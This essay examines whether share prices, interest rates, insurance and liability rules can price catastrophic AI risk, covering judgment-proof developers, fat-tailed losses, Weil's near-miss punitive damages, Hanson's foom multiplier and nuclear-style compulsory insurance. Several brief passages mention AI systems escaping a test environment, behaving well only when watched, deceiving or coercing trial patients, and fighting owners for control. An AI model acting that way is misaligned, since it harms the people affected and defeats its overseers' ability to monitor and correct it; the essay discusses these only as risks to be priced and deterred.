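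Even then, the effect might be too small. A single loss of $4.1 million in market value wouldn't persuade B to spend $10 million a year on a safeguard, though a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could lose far more than that.

### Looking for AI in interest rates

Share prices reveal little about the risk of extinction because they depend on profits that a company would earn only if people survived, but interest rates may reveal more. *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what is publicly known), a January 2023 essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that people who expect AI either to make them very rich or to kill them have less reason to save. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer higher interest.

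A standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, expresses the argument as

r = ρ + h + γ × g

where ρ is people's impatience, h the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth of consumption, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, growth is 2 percent, γ is 1 and nobody expects extinction. The rate is 3 percent. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to about 26 percent over ten years, would raise it to 6 percent.

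An expected boom would raise real interest rates even more. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it raises economic growth to 30 percent a year. If everyone expected such growth to begin in 20 years, a 30-year bond would have to pay about 3 percent a year for the first 20 years and 31 percent for the last ten, an average of about 12 percent. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 percent when their essay appeared. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, in the next 30 years.

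This is a clever test because a low rate counts against both outcomes. A high rate is harder to interpret, since the equation gives the same answer for a 3 percent chance of extinction as for 3 points of extra growth. Real rates can also rise because governments borrow more or because AI companies need money for data centres. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) listed high interest rates among the troubles of AI companies in November, since they make borrowing for data centres more expensive. Rates move for too many reasons for anyone to infer a probability of disaster from them.

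In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used a method closer to an event study, examining US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the equation above, lower real yields mean that investors expected less growth, thought extinction less likely, or both. Using their own model, Andrews and Farboodi similarly conclude that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or put less weight on extreme outcomes, good and bad.

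A less impressive release than expected could convince bond traders that AI is less dangerous, but it would be surprising if every new model had done so. The finding also rests on a small number of releases. Over several weeks, bond yields also move in response to other news, especially about inflation and the Federal Reserve. Developers often publish a model's safety tests on the day they release it, so the study can't separate investors' response to the model's dangers from their response to its abilities.

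### Should believers in doom bet against the market?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has repeatedly challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to say whether they have bet against the market. They should be able to profit if they are right and everyone else is wrong, so those who haven't placed such bets perhaps don't fully believe their own predictions.

The challenge is fair for disasters that leave the financial system working. An investor who expected B's model to cause a $10 billion loss could short B's stock by selling borrowed shares, buying them back at a lower price after the disaster and keeping the difference. The trade makes no sense for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the profit.

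Timing is a problem even when betting on smaller disasters. Someone who shorted Anthropic's shares at $83 would have been down 47 percent at the record price on 3 December, and a lender might have forced them to close the bet at a loss. Many people who fear AI also expect developers to earn enormous profits until something goes wrong, so they can own AI shares without contradicting themselves.

Chow and colleagues describe two trades whose benefits come before any AI catastrophe. The first is to bet on higher interest rates now and take the profit if other people become alarmed and rates rise. If a long-term bond loses 15 percent of its value when rates rise by one point, someone who has sold it short gains about that much. This works only if others become alarmed before the catastrophe. The second trade is to borrow money for 30 years and spend it now. Few people can borrow enough to make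 much difference to their lives, and those who are wrong about the catastrophe will have to repay the loan in old age.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, accepted a bet of the second kind. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If money could otherwise earn 2 percent a year after inflation, Yudkowsky's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of AI ending the world by that date above about 35 percent. The bet shows Yudkowsky was willing to back his view, but $100 is too little to affect market prices.

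The replies to Cowen defend the pessimists, but they weaken the case for relying on markets just as much. If well-informed people can't profit from knowing that a catastrophe is likely, they have little reason to trade on that knowledge, and prices won't reflect it however much developers disclose. Calm markets are then poor evidence that the danger is small, and they are unlikely to restrain the developers creating it.

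### What business customers check

A customer such as a hospital, when choosing between two models, only has to decide which is more likely to cause it problems. It doesn't need to estimate the developers' future profits.

Suppose a defect in an AI model would cost each of 400 hospitals $2.5 million. The yearly chance of this is 2 percent with developer B's model and 0.2 percent with developer A's, so each hospital expects to lose $50,000 a year with B and $5,000 with A. If the hospitals know this and would bear the losses themselves, each should be willing to pay up to $45,000 a year more for A's model. That totals $18 million a year, and B would be willing to spend $10 million on a safeguard to avoid losing it. If the same $1 billion loss would instead fall on companies that have no contract with either developer, the hospitals would pay nothing extra for A's model, even if they had read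 everything both developers published.

Before buying an AI service, businesses commonly ask whether the developer will train on their data, how long it keeps their records, who can read them and how often the service fails. Many ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines a supplier's controls over customer data. Some also look for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard requires a company to consider how its AI affects people outside the company, but certification confirms that the company has a process for managing risk, not that its model's risk is low.

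Safeguards that customers want can also protect other people. The controls that stop a thief from copying a hospital's records may help stop one from copying the model weights. Businesses also want models that reliably follow their users' instructions, and such models are less likely to access someone else's network without permission. Anthropic promotes its attention to safety to business customers, which suggests that at least some of them will pay for it. Customers have no such interest in preventing misuse by other users, since a hospital gains nothing when a developer stops a criminal on another account from designing an attack.

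Anthropic's revenue kept growing after it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, an average rate of about $33 billion a year. An estimate by the brokerage GF Securities, quoted in *Anthropic-Aktie*, put the annual rate at the end of October at about $81 billion. This doesn't prove that customers ignored the disclosure, because sales might have grown faster without it. But any business Anthropic lost because of the disclosure was small compared with the growth.

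Large customers could apply more pressure. Anthropic told investors that it depends on a few customers and distributors, including SpaceX and Microsoft, for much of its revenue. But the Pentagon, the only customer known to have punished Anthropic over safeguards in 2026, wanted fewer of them. It asked to use Anthropic's models without restriction, and Amodei refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, WGCU reported. A customer that wants to do something dangerous may prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards, and accurate disclosure would help it find that developer.

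### Indemnities and certificates

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began promising to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, and Anthropic followed. These promises usually have conditions. Microsoft, for example, requires customers to keep its content filters on and not to try to infringe copyright.

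If B indemnifies the hospital against copyright losses, the hospital no longer has a reason to care whether B's model copies more than A's, but B does, because it will pay the claims. The developer therefore bears the cost of copyright risk even if the customer doesn't understand that risk. The condition about filters also gives the customer a reason to stay careful.

Developers offer this protection because buyers asked for it. A company that publishes text written by a model can be sued for copying, so its lawyers raise the subject before signing a contract. Buyers don't have the same reason to demand an indemnity for strangers injured by other users. Standard indemnities don't cover such injuries, and the fee caps in developers' contracts limit most of what customers can recover.

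Certification could in principle do more to protect outsiders, because a standard can cover whatever its writers think is important. AIUC, an insurance start-up, published AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, including controls against helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. An outside auditor checks a company's controls, and testers probe the agent at least every three months. A buyer who requires the certificate to protect its own data therefore also secures some protection for outsiders.

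The protection a certificate provides depends on what it covers. A company that sells a customer-service agent built on B's model can restrict what the agent does, test it against hostile users and earn the certificate. It can't improve the security around B's model weights, and its controls have no effect on people who use B's model through another product. If buyers required certificates from the agent's seller and never asked about B, the market for safe agents could thrive while B's worst risks stayed the same.

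## Why the largest losses may have no price

Most of the examples so far have used a loss of $1 billion or less, which a large developer could probably pay. The fifth premise is that the cost of risk changes what developers do even for the worst losses, which could be a thousand times larger. There are five reasons to doubt it. The developer may be unable to pay. There is no record of such losses to learn from. Their average may be impossible to estimate. They may hit so many policyholders at once that no insurer could spread them. And if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compensate. Better disclosure would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

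### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose B has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve the chance, preventing $500 million of expected harm a year. But B can't pay more than its $100 billion, so its own expected bill is only $100 million a year. B declines to buy the precaution because it would reduce that bill by only $50 million a year.

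Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such a person takes too little care and may take up an activity he ought to avoid. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, only because it could never pay for them.

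Reddy goes further and argues that once a firm's liability exceeds what it can pay, spending more on safety doesn't reduce its expected cost. This is true of precautions that limit the size of a disaster. If B could halve the loss to $500 billion, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save itself nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way. A precaution that makes the disaster less likely does save B money, and B would buy the $300 million precaution if it had at least $600 billion to lose.

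That calculation assumes strict liability. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence, because a defendant that has taken proper care owes nothing. B would then compare the precaution's $300 million cost with its whole expected bill instead of half of it. It would buy the precaution if it had $300 billion to lose, but still not if it had $100 billion.

B also has little reason to insure. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $1 billion a year, and nine-tenths of that would cover losses B would never bear. Real firms seem to respond to such incentives. Trout cites studies of pollution, including one of oil and gas drillers, that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem.

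Some developers are worth far more than $100 billion. In December 2026, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Even a developer worth that much might be unable to pay for a $1 trillion loss, because its value depends on future profits, and the disaster would destroy many of them as customers left and governments shut models down. If B were worth $1.25 trillion and lost 90 percent of its value, its owners could raise at most about $125 billion by selling the company, and the victims would go without most of their compensation.

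The high valuation still gives shareholders a reason to take care, because they lose the money whether it goes to victims or vanishes. If the disaster would wipe out all $1.25 trillion, halving a 0.1 percent chance of it is worth $625 million a year to them, about twice what the precaution costs. Trout similarly criticises the standard model of judgment-proof firms for ignoring future profits. But this incentive stops growing once the loss exceeds the company's value. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, halving its chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society and still only $625 million to B's shareholders. They would have even less reason to take care if they expected the government to rescue the company.

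Shareholders may prefer the more dangerous plan because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and can either test a new model for a year, which brings a certain gain of $10 billion, or release it now. Releasing now has a 95 percent chance of gaining $20 billion and a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Waiting leaves the shareholders with $110 billion. Releasing now leaves them with either $120 billion or nothing, an average of $114 billion, which is $4 billion more than if they wait. Once the victims' losses are included, releasing now is on average $41 billion worse than waiting.

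Debt makes the gamble more attractive to shareholders. If B had borrowed $90 billion of its $100 billion, their average gain from releasing now would rise to $8.5 billion, because the lenders would bear most of the company's loss. Lenders who understood the danger would charge B more, so disclosure could help. But lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centres, generally collect before accident victims do, so they stand to lose less.

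Disclosure doesn't increase the amount B can pay. Even if B published a perfect estimate of its risk, an investor who relied on it would subtract $100 million a year from B's profits for damages, not $1 billion. Disclosure becomes more useful if the law also requires B to carry insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their care, and less careful when they can't. Published test results would make B's care easier to observe. But the insurer would price the loss only up to the policy limit, and the policies sold today have limits that are tiny compared with $1 trillion.

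### No record to learn from

No AI system has caused a $1 trillion loss, but the record is too short to show that the risk is small. Suppose five developers have each gone four years without such a loss. If each had a 14 percent chance of causing one every year, a clean record this long would still happen about one time in 20. To rule out a yearly chance above 0.1 percent with the same confidence, an insurer would need about 3,000 developer-years without such a loss, most of them with models that would by then be obsolete.

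Nuclear insurers also had little data, but Reddy points out that reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited how reactors could fail, and insurers could check their estimates against earlier incidents.

Trout's review of past catastrophes suggests that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have thought of but badly with the rest. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The 11 September attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

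Life insurers already had models of epidemics and came through the 2020 pandemic fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses against interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many of these insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Disclosure therefore helps more with this problem than with the others. If a developer publishes an unfamiliar way in which its model escaped a test environment, insurers can add it to their list of things that might go wrong. Trout argues that even a very uncertain model of a danger is much better than not having considered it. But a developer can't disclose a danger it hasn't noticed, and nobody can disclose the frequency of something that has never happened. An insurer could know exactly what kind of disaster to fear from B and still have no good way to tell whether the yearly chance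 is 0.1 or 0.01 percent.

### When the average does not settle

Even a long record is of limited use if the largest losses dominate the average. Suppose B has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss above $100 million, and the chance of exceeding any larger size falls in proportion to the size. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is then 0.1 percent, and the chance of one above $10 billion is 0.01 percent. This is a case of the formula

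P(loss > x) = 1% × ($100 million / x)^α

with α equal to 1. An insurer that pays for the part of each loss between $100 million and $1 billion expects to pay about $2.3 million a year. An insurer that pays for the part between $1 billion and $10 billion expects to pay the same, because that layer is ten times as wide but losses are only a tenth as likely to reach it. Every further tenfold layer adds another $2.3 million, so the total expected loss has no limit.

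The result depends heavily on α, which sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each layer for three values of α.

| Part of the loss | α = 1.2 | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | $1.8 million | $2.3 million | $2.9 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.2 million | $2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $0.7 million | $2.3 million | $7.3 million |
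| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $0.5 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| Everything above $1 trillion | $0.8 million | No limit | No limit |

With α at 1.2, the layers shrink and add up to $5 million. With α at 0.8, they grow, so the worst imaginable disasters contribute the most to the total. Real losses can't be infinite, because the world has only so much to lose, but with α at 0.8 the average would depend mainly on the maximum loss the insurer assumed.

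An insurer would struggle to tell these cases apart. The standard error of an estimate of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of large losses on record. If α were 1, the standard error after 20 losses above $100 million would be about 0.22, too large to distinguish 0.8 from 1.2 with confidence. B would take about 2,000 years to produce 20 such losses.

Insurers get around this by limiting what they pay. For a policy that covers the first $1 billion of these losses, expected claims are between $2.8 million and $3.9 million a year for all three values of α. For a $1 trillion policy, they are between $5.2 million and $27.5 million. Leung and colleagues list a bounded maximum loss as one condition for insurability. A policy limit meets that condition for the insurer, but the people harmed still suffer any losses above the limit.

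Pooling doesn't solve the problem either. Trout and colleagues warn that if AI losses have sufficiently heavy tails, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. If the tail index α is 1, for example, the largest loss among ten times as many policies is typically about ten times as large, so losses per policy are no steadier in the bigger pool.

The best-known version of this problem comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examined risks with "fat tails", where the chance of more extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5 percent and above 20°C at about 1 percent, and called these estimates "unbelievably crude". Nobody has observed a world that warm, so any estimate rests largely on assumptions.

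Weitzman's result concerns human welfare as well as money. Losing a dollar hurts people more when they are already poor, and in the worst outcomes everyone is very poor. He showed that experience alone can't rule out enough of these outcomes to keep the expected value of an extra dollar finite. Taken literally, this would justify giving up almost anything today to have a little more in a catastrophe. Weitzman avoided the infinity by putting a finite but presumably very large value on preventing the end of civilisation or the natural world. Any cost-benefit calculation then depends heavily on that value.

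The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. People with such preferences would spend nearly everything they had to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin, such as from a giant asteroid strike, but real societies don't do this.

Nordhaus's reply is a persuasive argument against an infinite expected cost, but an insurer also needs to know which finite number to use. The expected cost of losses up to $1 trillion is finite but varies about fivefold across the values of α in the table.

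Disclosure would do little to help estimate α, which depends largely on how far damage spreads through hospital networks, power grids or a population without immunity. Developers have no special knowledge of that. A developer could show that it can shut down every copy of a model within minutes, which might rule out some of the largest losses, but this evidence wouldn't apply to a stolen model.

### When one cause hits everyone

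Insurance works best when a bad year for one customer is an ordinary year for the others. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far customers' losses move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. If σ is the standard deviation of one customer's yearly claims, then for n similar customers

standard deviation of the average claim = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If an insurer has 400 customers whose claims are uncorrelated, the average claim varies 5 percent as much as a single customer's. If the correlation between any two customers' claims is 0.1, the average varies 32 percent as much, and increasing the number of customers to 10,000 makes almost no difference.

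A defect in one developer's model is one of several ways AI losses can become correlated. Trout and colleagues also describe attacks that work on every company's models and instructions that spread themselves from one AI agent to another. Agents from different companies might also set off a chain reaction that nobody intended, much as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. A court can cause correlated losses without any accident, because a single appeal ruling that widens developers' liability makes claims against all of them more expensive on the same day. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

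Some of these risks are smaller than they look. Trout and colleagues note that most companies building on AI models keep a backup from another developer, and that developers quickly patch the flaws researchers find. A backup works well when the main developer has an outage, but offers little protection against an attack that also works on the backup model.

The largest losses would strain the whole insurance industry. According to Trout, American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital to support all the home, car and business policies they sell. A $1 trillion loss would use up nearly all of it, and the same disaster would probably lower the value of the shares and bonds in which insurers hold that capital. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

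Disclosure can help an insurer stay solvent by showing which of its customers rely on B. But it doesn't make those customers' losses independent, and any customer the insurer turns away is left without a price for the risk.

### When nobody is left to collect

An insurer could sell a policy against human extinction for one dollar and never pay a claim. Competition between insurers would therefore drive the premium to zero, however likely extinction was. Nobody would be left to sue or to award damages. Share prices don't reflect the harm either. A catastrophe that left survivors but no working courts or banks would raise much the same problem.

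The unpriced harm could be enormous even if extinction were very unlikely. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion a year. If B were worth $1.25 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss from the same chance would be $1.25 million a year. The comparison is crude because the agencies' figures reflect what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, though it also leaves out the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

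Executives and shareholders would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any price. But each of them mainly considers their own death and the deaths of people close to them, not all eight billion. An executive who expects a competitor to build the same dangerous model anyway may also see little benefit in holding back.

No amount of disclosure would let insurers, courts or investors price extinction. A frightening test result might persuade legislators to stop a project or employees to leave it, but they would be responding to the danger itself rather than to a market price.

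### What partial pricing can still do

A developer might reduce its largest risks while trying to save money on smaller ones. Trout argues that catastrophes short of extinction are probably correlated with extinction to some extent, so reducing the risk of such catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction. B's $300 million precaution saves it only $50 million a year on the $1 trillion loss. If the precaution also prevented $250 million a year of ordinary claims, B would break even, and any further saving would make it worth buying. Protecting model weights from theft and monitoring AI agents could plausibly reduce both ordinary claims and the largest losses.

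Other precautions don't overlap in this way. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone design a pathogen may not prevent a single claim in an ordinary year. B might even move engineers from that work to fixing the faults that raise its premium. A good record on small incidents could also be misleading. If a model behaved well only when watched, training away its visible mistakes would lower B's premium without making a disaster less likely, and might encourage B to give the model more access.

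Insurers cover some catastrophes up to a limit, so they can offer useful protection without pricing the whole loss. Trout and colleagues describe how American insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, and the country's reactor operators are jointly responsible for about the next $13 billion. Terrorism insurance also recovered after 2001, although it needed federal support.

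However, cover on this scale would barely change B's decision. Halving the chance of the $1 trillion loss would save the insurer of the first $500 million only $250,000 a year in expected claims. Even if a pool covered the first $13.5 billion, the expected saving would be $6.75 million, far less than the precaution's $300 million cost. Insurers might still reduce the danger through inspections, as they do at nuclear plants, but they would bear very little of the possible loss. Limits may not rise much as insurers gain experience, either. Trout notes that the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers, adjusted for inflation, has not risen substantially since 1957.

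A refusal to insure can also serve as a warning and sometimes changes behaviour. In the early years of nuclear power, electricity companies largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. Before 2000, insurers excluded losses from the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, and pressed customers to repair their systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the loss of terrorism cover grounded airliners and halted large construction projects, because bank loans required such cover.

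An insurer's refusal to cover a developer is a much weaker warning when nobody requires the insurance. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and it still raised $81 billion. Insurers may also refuse to cover a careful developer because they can't estimate the risk or spread it. If they exclude $1 trillion losses for two developers, the exclusion gives a customer no reason to choose the safer one.

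## Proposals to put a price on catastrophic losses

B has $100 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A $300 million precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but B doesn't buy it because it would save B only $50 million. Lawyers and insurance researchers have proposed several ways to close this gap. A simple test of each proposal is how much the precaution would save B under it, since B buys the precaution only if it saves B more than $300 million.

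### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. Courts would do this after accidents that did little harm but could easily have been ruinous, when the developer can still pay. If a victim sued, the court would award ordinary compensation and then add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's own loss, to cover the part of the risk for which no court could collect damages after a catastrophe.

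Suppose near misses are 100 times as likely as catastrophes, and each near miss does $50 million of damage. B's 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophe then implies a 10 percent yearly chance of a near miss. B could pay only $100 billion of a $1 trillion loss, leaving $900 billion unpaid. If the court charges B one-hundredth of the unpaid amount after each near miss, B owes $9 billion, which it can afford. B now expects to pay $900 million a year for near misses and $100 million a year for catastrophes, which adds up to the full $1 billion of expected harm. A precaution that halves the chance of both would save B $500 million a year, so B buys it.

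Weil gives the general rule in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uncollectable harm that the developer should have expected from its conduct. For a year of B's operations, N is 0.1 percent of $900 billion, or $900 million. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, $50 million. CT is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected, which is 10 percent of $50 million, or $5 million. CP is ten times CT, so multiplying N by the ratio of CP to CT gives the same $9 billion.

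The last fraction adjusts for the kind of accident. EP measures how much the uncollectable risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury, and EA is the average of that measure across all the model's compensable harms. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only a tenth, EP is 0.2. In Weil's example of an accident with a high EP, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting patients honestly and deceives or coerces them into taking part. EP would be much lower for a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy.

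The formula also makes it hard for B to save money by reducing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If B halved the number of near misses in this way, CT would halve, the charge for each near miss would double to $18 billion, and B would still expect to pay $900 million a year. But if B eliminated near misses altogether, it would pay nothing, even though the danger would remain.

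The arithmetic works only if CT is the harm expected in advance. Weil suggests that courts could use the harm the system has done, since its developer would presumably withdraw it after a revealing accident. If B's first near miss did $50 million of damage, that method would make CT $50 million and the award only $900 million. B's expected bill for near misses would then be $90 million a year, a tenth of what it should be, because a near miss happens in only one year in ten and the award would not be scaled up to cover the other nine.

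Weil would estimate N from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another the chance that a capable model would take it. If these were 20 percent and 0.5 percent, the probability for that route would be their product, 0.1 percent. The sum across routes is a lower bound, because it leaves out any route nobody thought to test. Jurors would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer trained or released the model, so dated test results would be valuable evidence.

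It is much less clear how a jury would estimate the number of near misses per catastrophe. B would owe $9 billion after each near miss if the number is 100, but only $9 million if it is 100,000. Weil argues that the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed weakened safeguards and broken containment, the same failures that the gravest scenarios would involve. That makes it a good candidate for punitive damages, but nobody has seen enough such incidents to say whether 100 or 100,000 is closer to the true number.

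Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and erratic, and suspects that developers may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. Lawyers who reduced the chance of losing a $9 billion case by ten percentage points would be worth $900 million. Weil replies in the AXRP interview that juries don't need to be accurate, because developers will expect to pay about the right amount as long as juries don't lean systematically high or low.

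This is right for moderate errors but not for very large ones. If one jury in 100 awarded $900 billion and the others awarded nothing, the average award would be the correct $9 billion. But B can't pay more than $100 billion, so it would pay only $1 billion on average. Erratic juries would therefore undercharge B even if they were unbiased.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness. A legislature could drop that requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be acceptable, and B's $9 billion is 180 times the victim's loss. In 2007 the court added that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Weil's best precedent is from 1993, when the court upheld an award 526 times the compensation,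 partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did.

Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that his method struggles with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. Near misses must also be frequent enough that a company can pay the share of the loss charged for each one. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay at most one-hundredth of a $10 trillion loss, so there would have to be at least 100 near misses for every such catastrophe. If human extinction counts as an $80 quadrillion loss, at $10 million a life, there would have to be at least 800,000 near misses for every extinction.

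### Hanson's multiplier

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would spare the court from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. His proposal is aimed at "foom", a nickname for an AI system that improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. In Hanson (2023), *Foom Liability*, the damages are

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

where H is the harm to the victims, M a fixed amount above zero and F a multiplier above one. N here is the number of eight warning signs that helped to cause the harm. The signs are that the system:

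- was improving itself
- acted as an agent
- had a wide range of tasks
- deceived people intentionally
- had owners who monitored it negligently
- changed its values greatly
- fought its owners for control of itself
- stole other people's property

Suppose an accident does $50 million of harm, M is $10 million, F is 2 and four signs contributed. The developer would owe the harm plus M, or $60 million, times 2 to the fourth power, which comes to $960 million. With all eight signs it would owe about $15 billion. Because M is above zero, a developer could owe damages even for an incident that hurt nobody. Hanson later added that much of the money should go to a far wider group than the victims.

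A jury can decide whether a model deceived someone more easily than it can estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance. But whoever chooses F would still need to estimate the risk. Without that estimate, nobody could know that F would have to be about 3.5 to match the $9 billion charge in the earlier example. Two of the signs have also become ordinary since 2023, as most commercial AI agents now act for themselves and have a wide range of tasks. Even with F at 2, many routine accidents would therefore cost four times the harm done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who usually dismisses such measures, said he could see the rule helping if every country enforced it.

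### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the American law on nuclear accidents to AI. The rules would apply to a "critical AI occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable to third parties, even if it had been careful, and it would have to carry insurance. In return, the law would cap its liability.

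Bankruptcy already caps what developers pay, so a legal cap isn't necessarily a favour to them. If the law set the cap at $200 billion and required B to insure up to it, B would be liable for twice as much as it is now. With an accurate premium, the precaution would then save B $100 million a year, which is more than it saves now but still well short of its $300 million cost. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful. In this example he would be wrong, because B would buy the precaution if the cap were above $600 billion.

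The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the law he takes as his model, now works in layers:

1. Each nuclear operator must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell, currently about $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, including those whose plants had nothing to do with it. Trout and colleagues put this layer at about $13 billion, which is well over $100 million per reactor.
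3. Above that, operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

The insurers' engineers inspect the plants regularly and give the operators their reports and recommendations. Trout expects AI insurers to do the same, because they would have few past claims to base prices on and so would have to study how a disaster could happen and watch what developers do. He also expects them to pay for safety research. An insurer normally hesitates to fund research because its competitors benefit too, but a pool that covers the whole industry has no competitors.

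Requiring insurance also helps when developers are overconfident. A developer that underestimates the danger may disregard the risk of a court judgment because it never expects to face one, but it still has to pay a premium every year.

It would be hard to find anyone to sell a $200 billion policy. Trout's later research suggests that one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover, and he now recommends requiring only about $2 billion. With $2 billion of cover, the precaution would reduce expected claims by $1 million a year, so B would have no financial reason to buy it. Whether B took the precaution would then depend almost entirely on the inspectors.

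Weil's 2026 version of compulsory insurance would require the insurer to publish its assessment of the developer's risk and would make the insurer liable if the assessment was false. Investors and customers could then read an assessment by an insurer that had seen the developer's private test results. This would be particularly useful for risks above the policy limit, which the premium does not reflect.

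### Making rivals pay for each other's accidents

The second layer of Price-Anderson gives every nuclear operator a reason to care about safety at other operators' plants. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar rule for frontier AI, modelled on the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the other developers would owe the rest.

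Suppose B has four rivals with $200 billion each. After a $1 trillion loss, B would pay its $100 billion and the rivals their combined $800 billion. Halving the chance of such a loss would save each rival $100 million a year and B $50 million, a total of $450 million. The $300 million precaution would cost more than any one company would save, but less than they would save together. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that companies in this position might set up their own insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing for clients.

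*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier AI developers, meaning an insurer owned by the developers it covers. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow for this job, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation into what went wrong. All three work at AIUC, which would be an obvious candidate to advise such an insurer.

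Members of a mutual would pay premiums into a shared fund and agree to cover losses that exceed it. Each would then have a reason to ask how the others test their models and protect their weights. The mutual would send inspectors so that rivals don't have to open their files to each other directly. A member that ignored the inspectors would pay more or lose its cover, and if the law required cover, losing it would mean shutting down.

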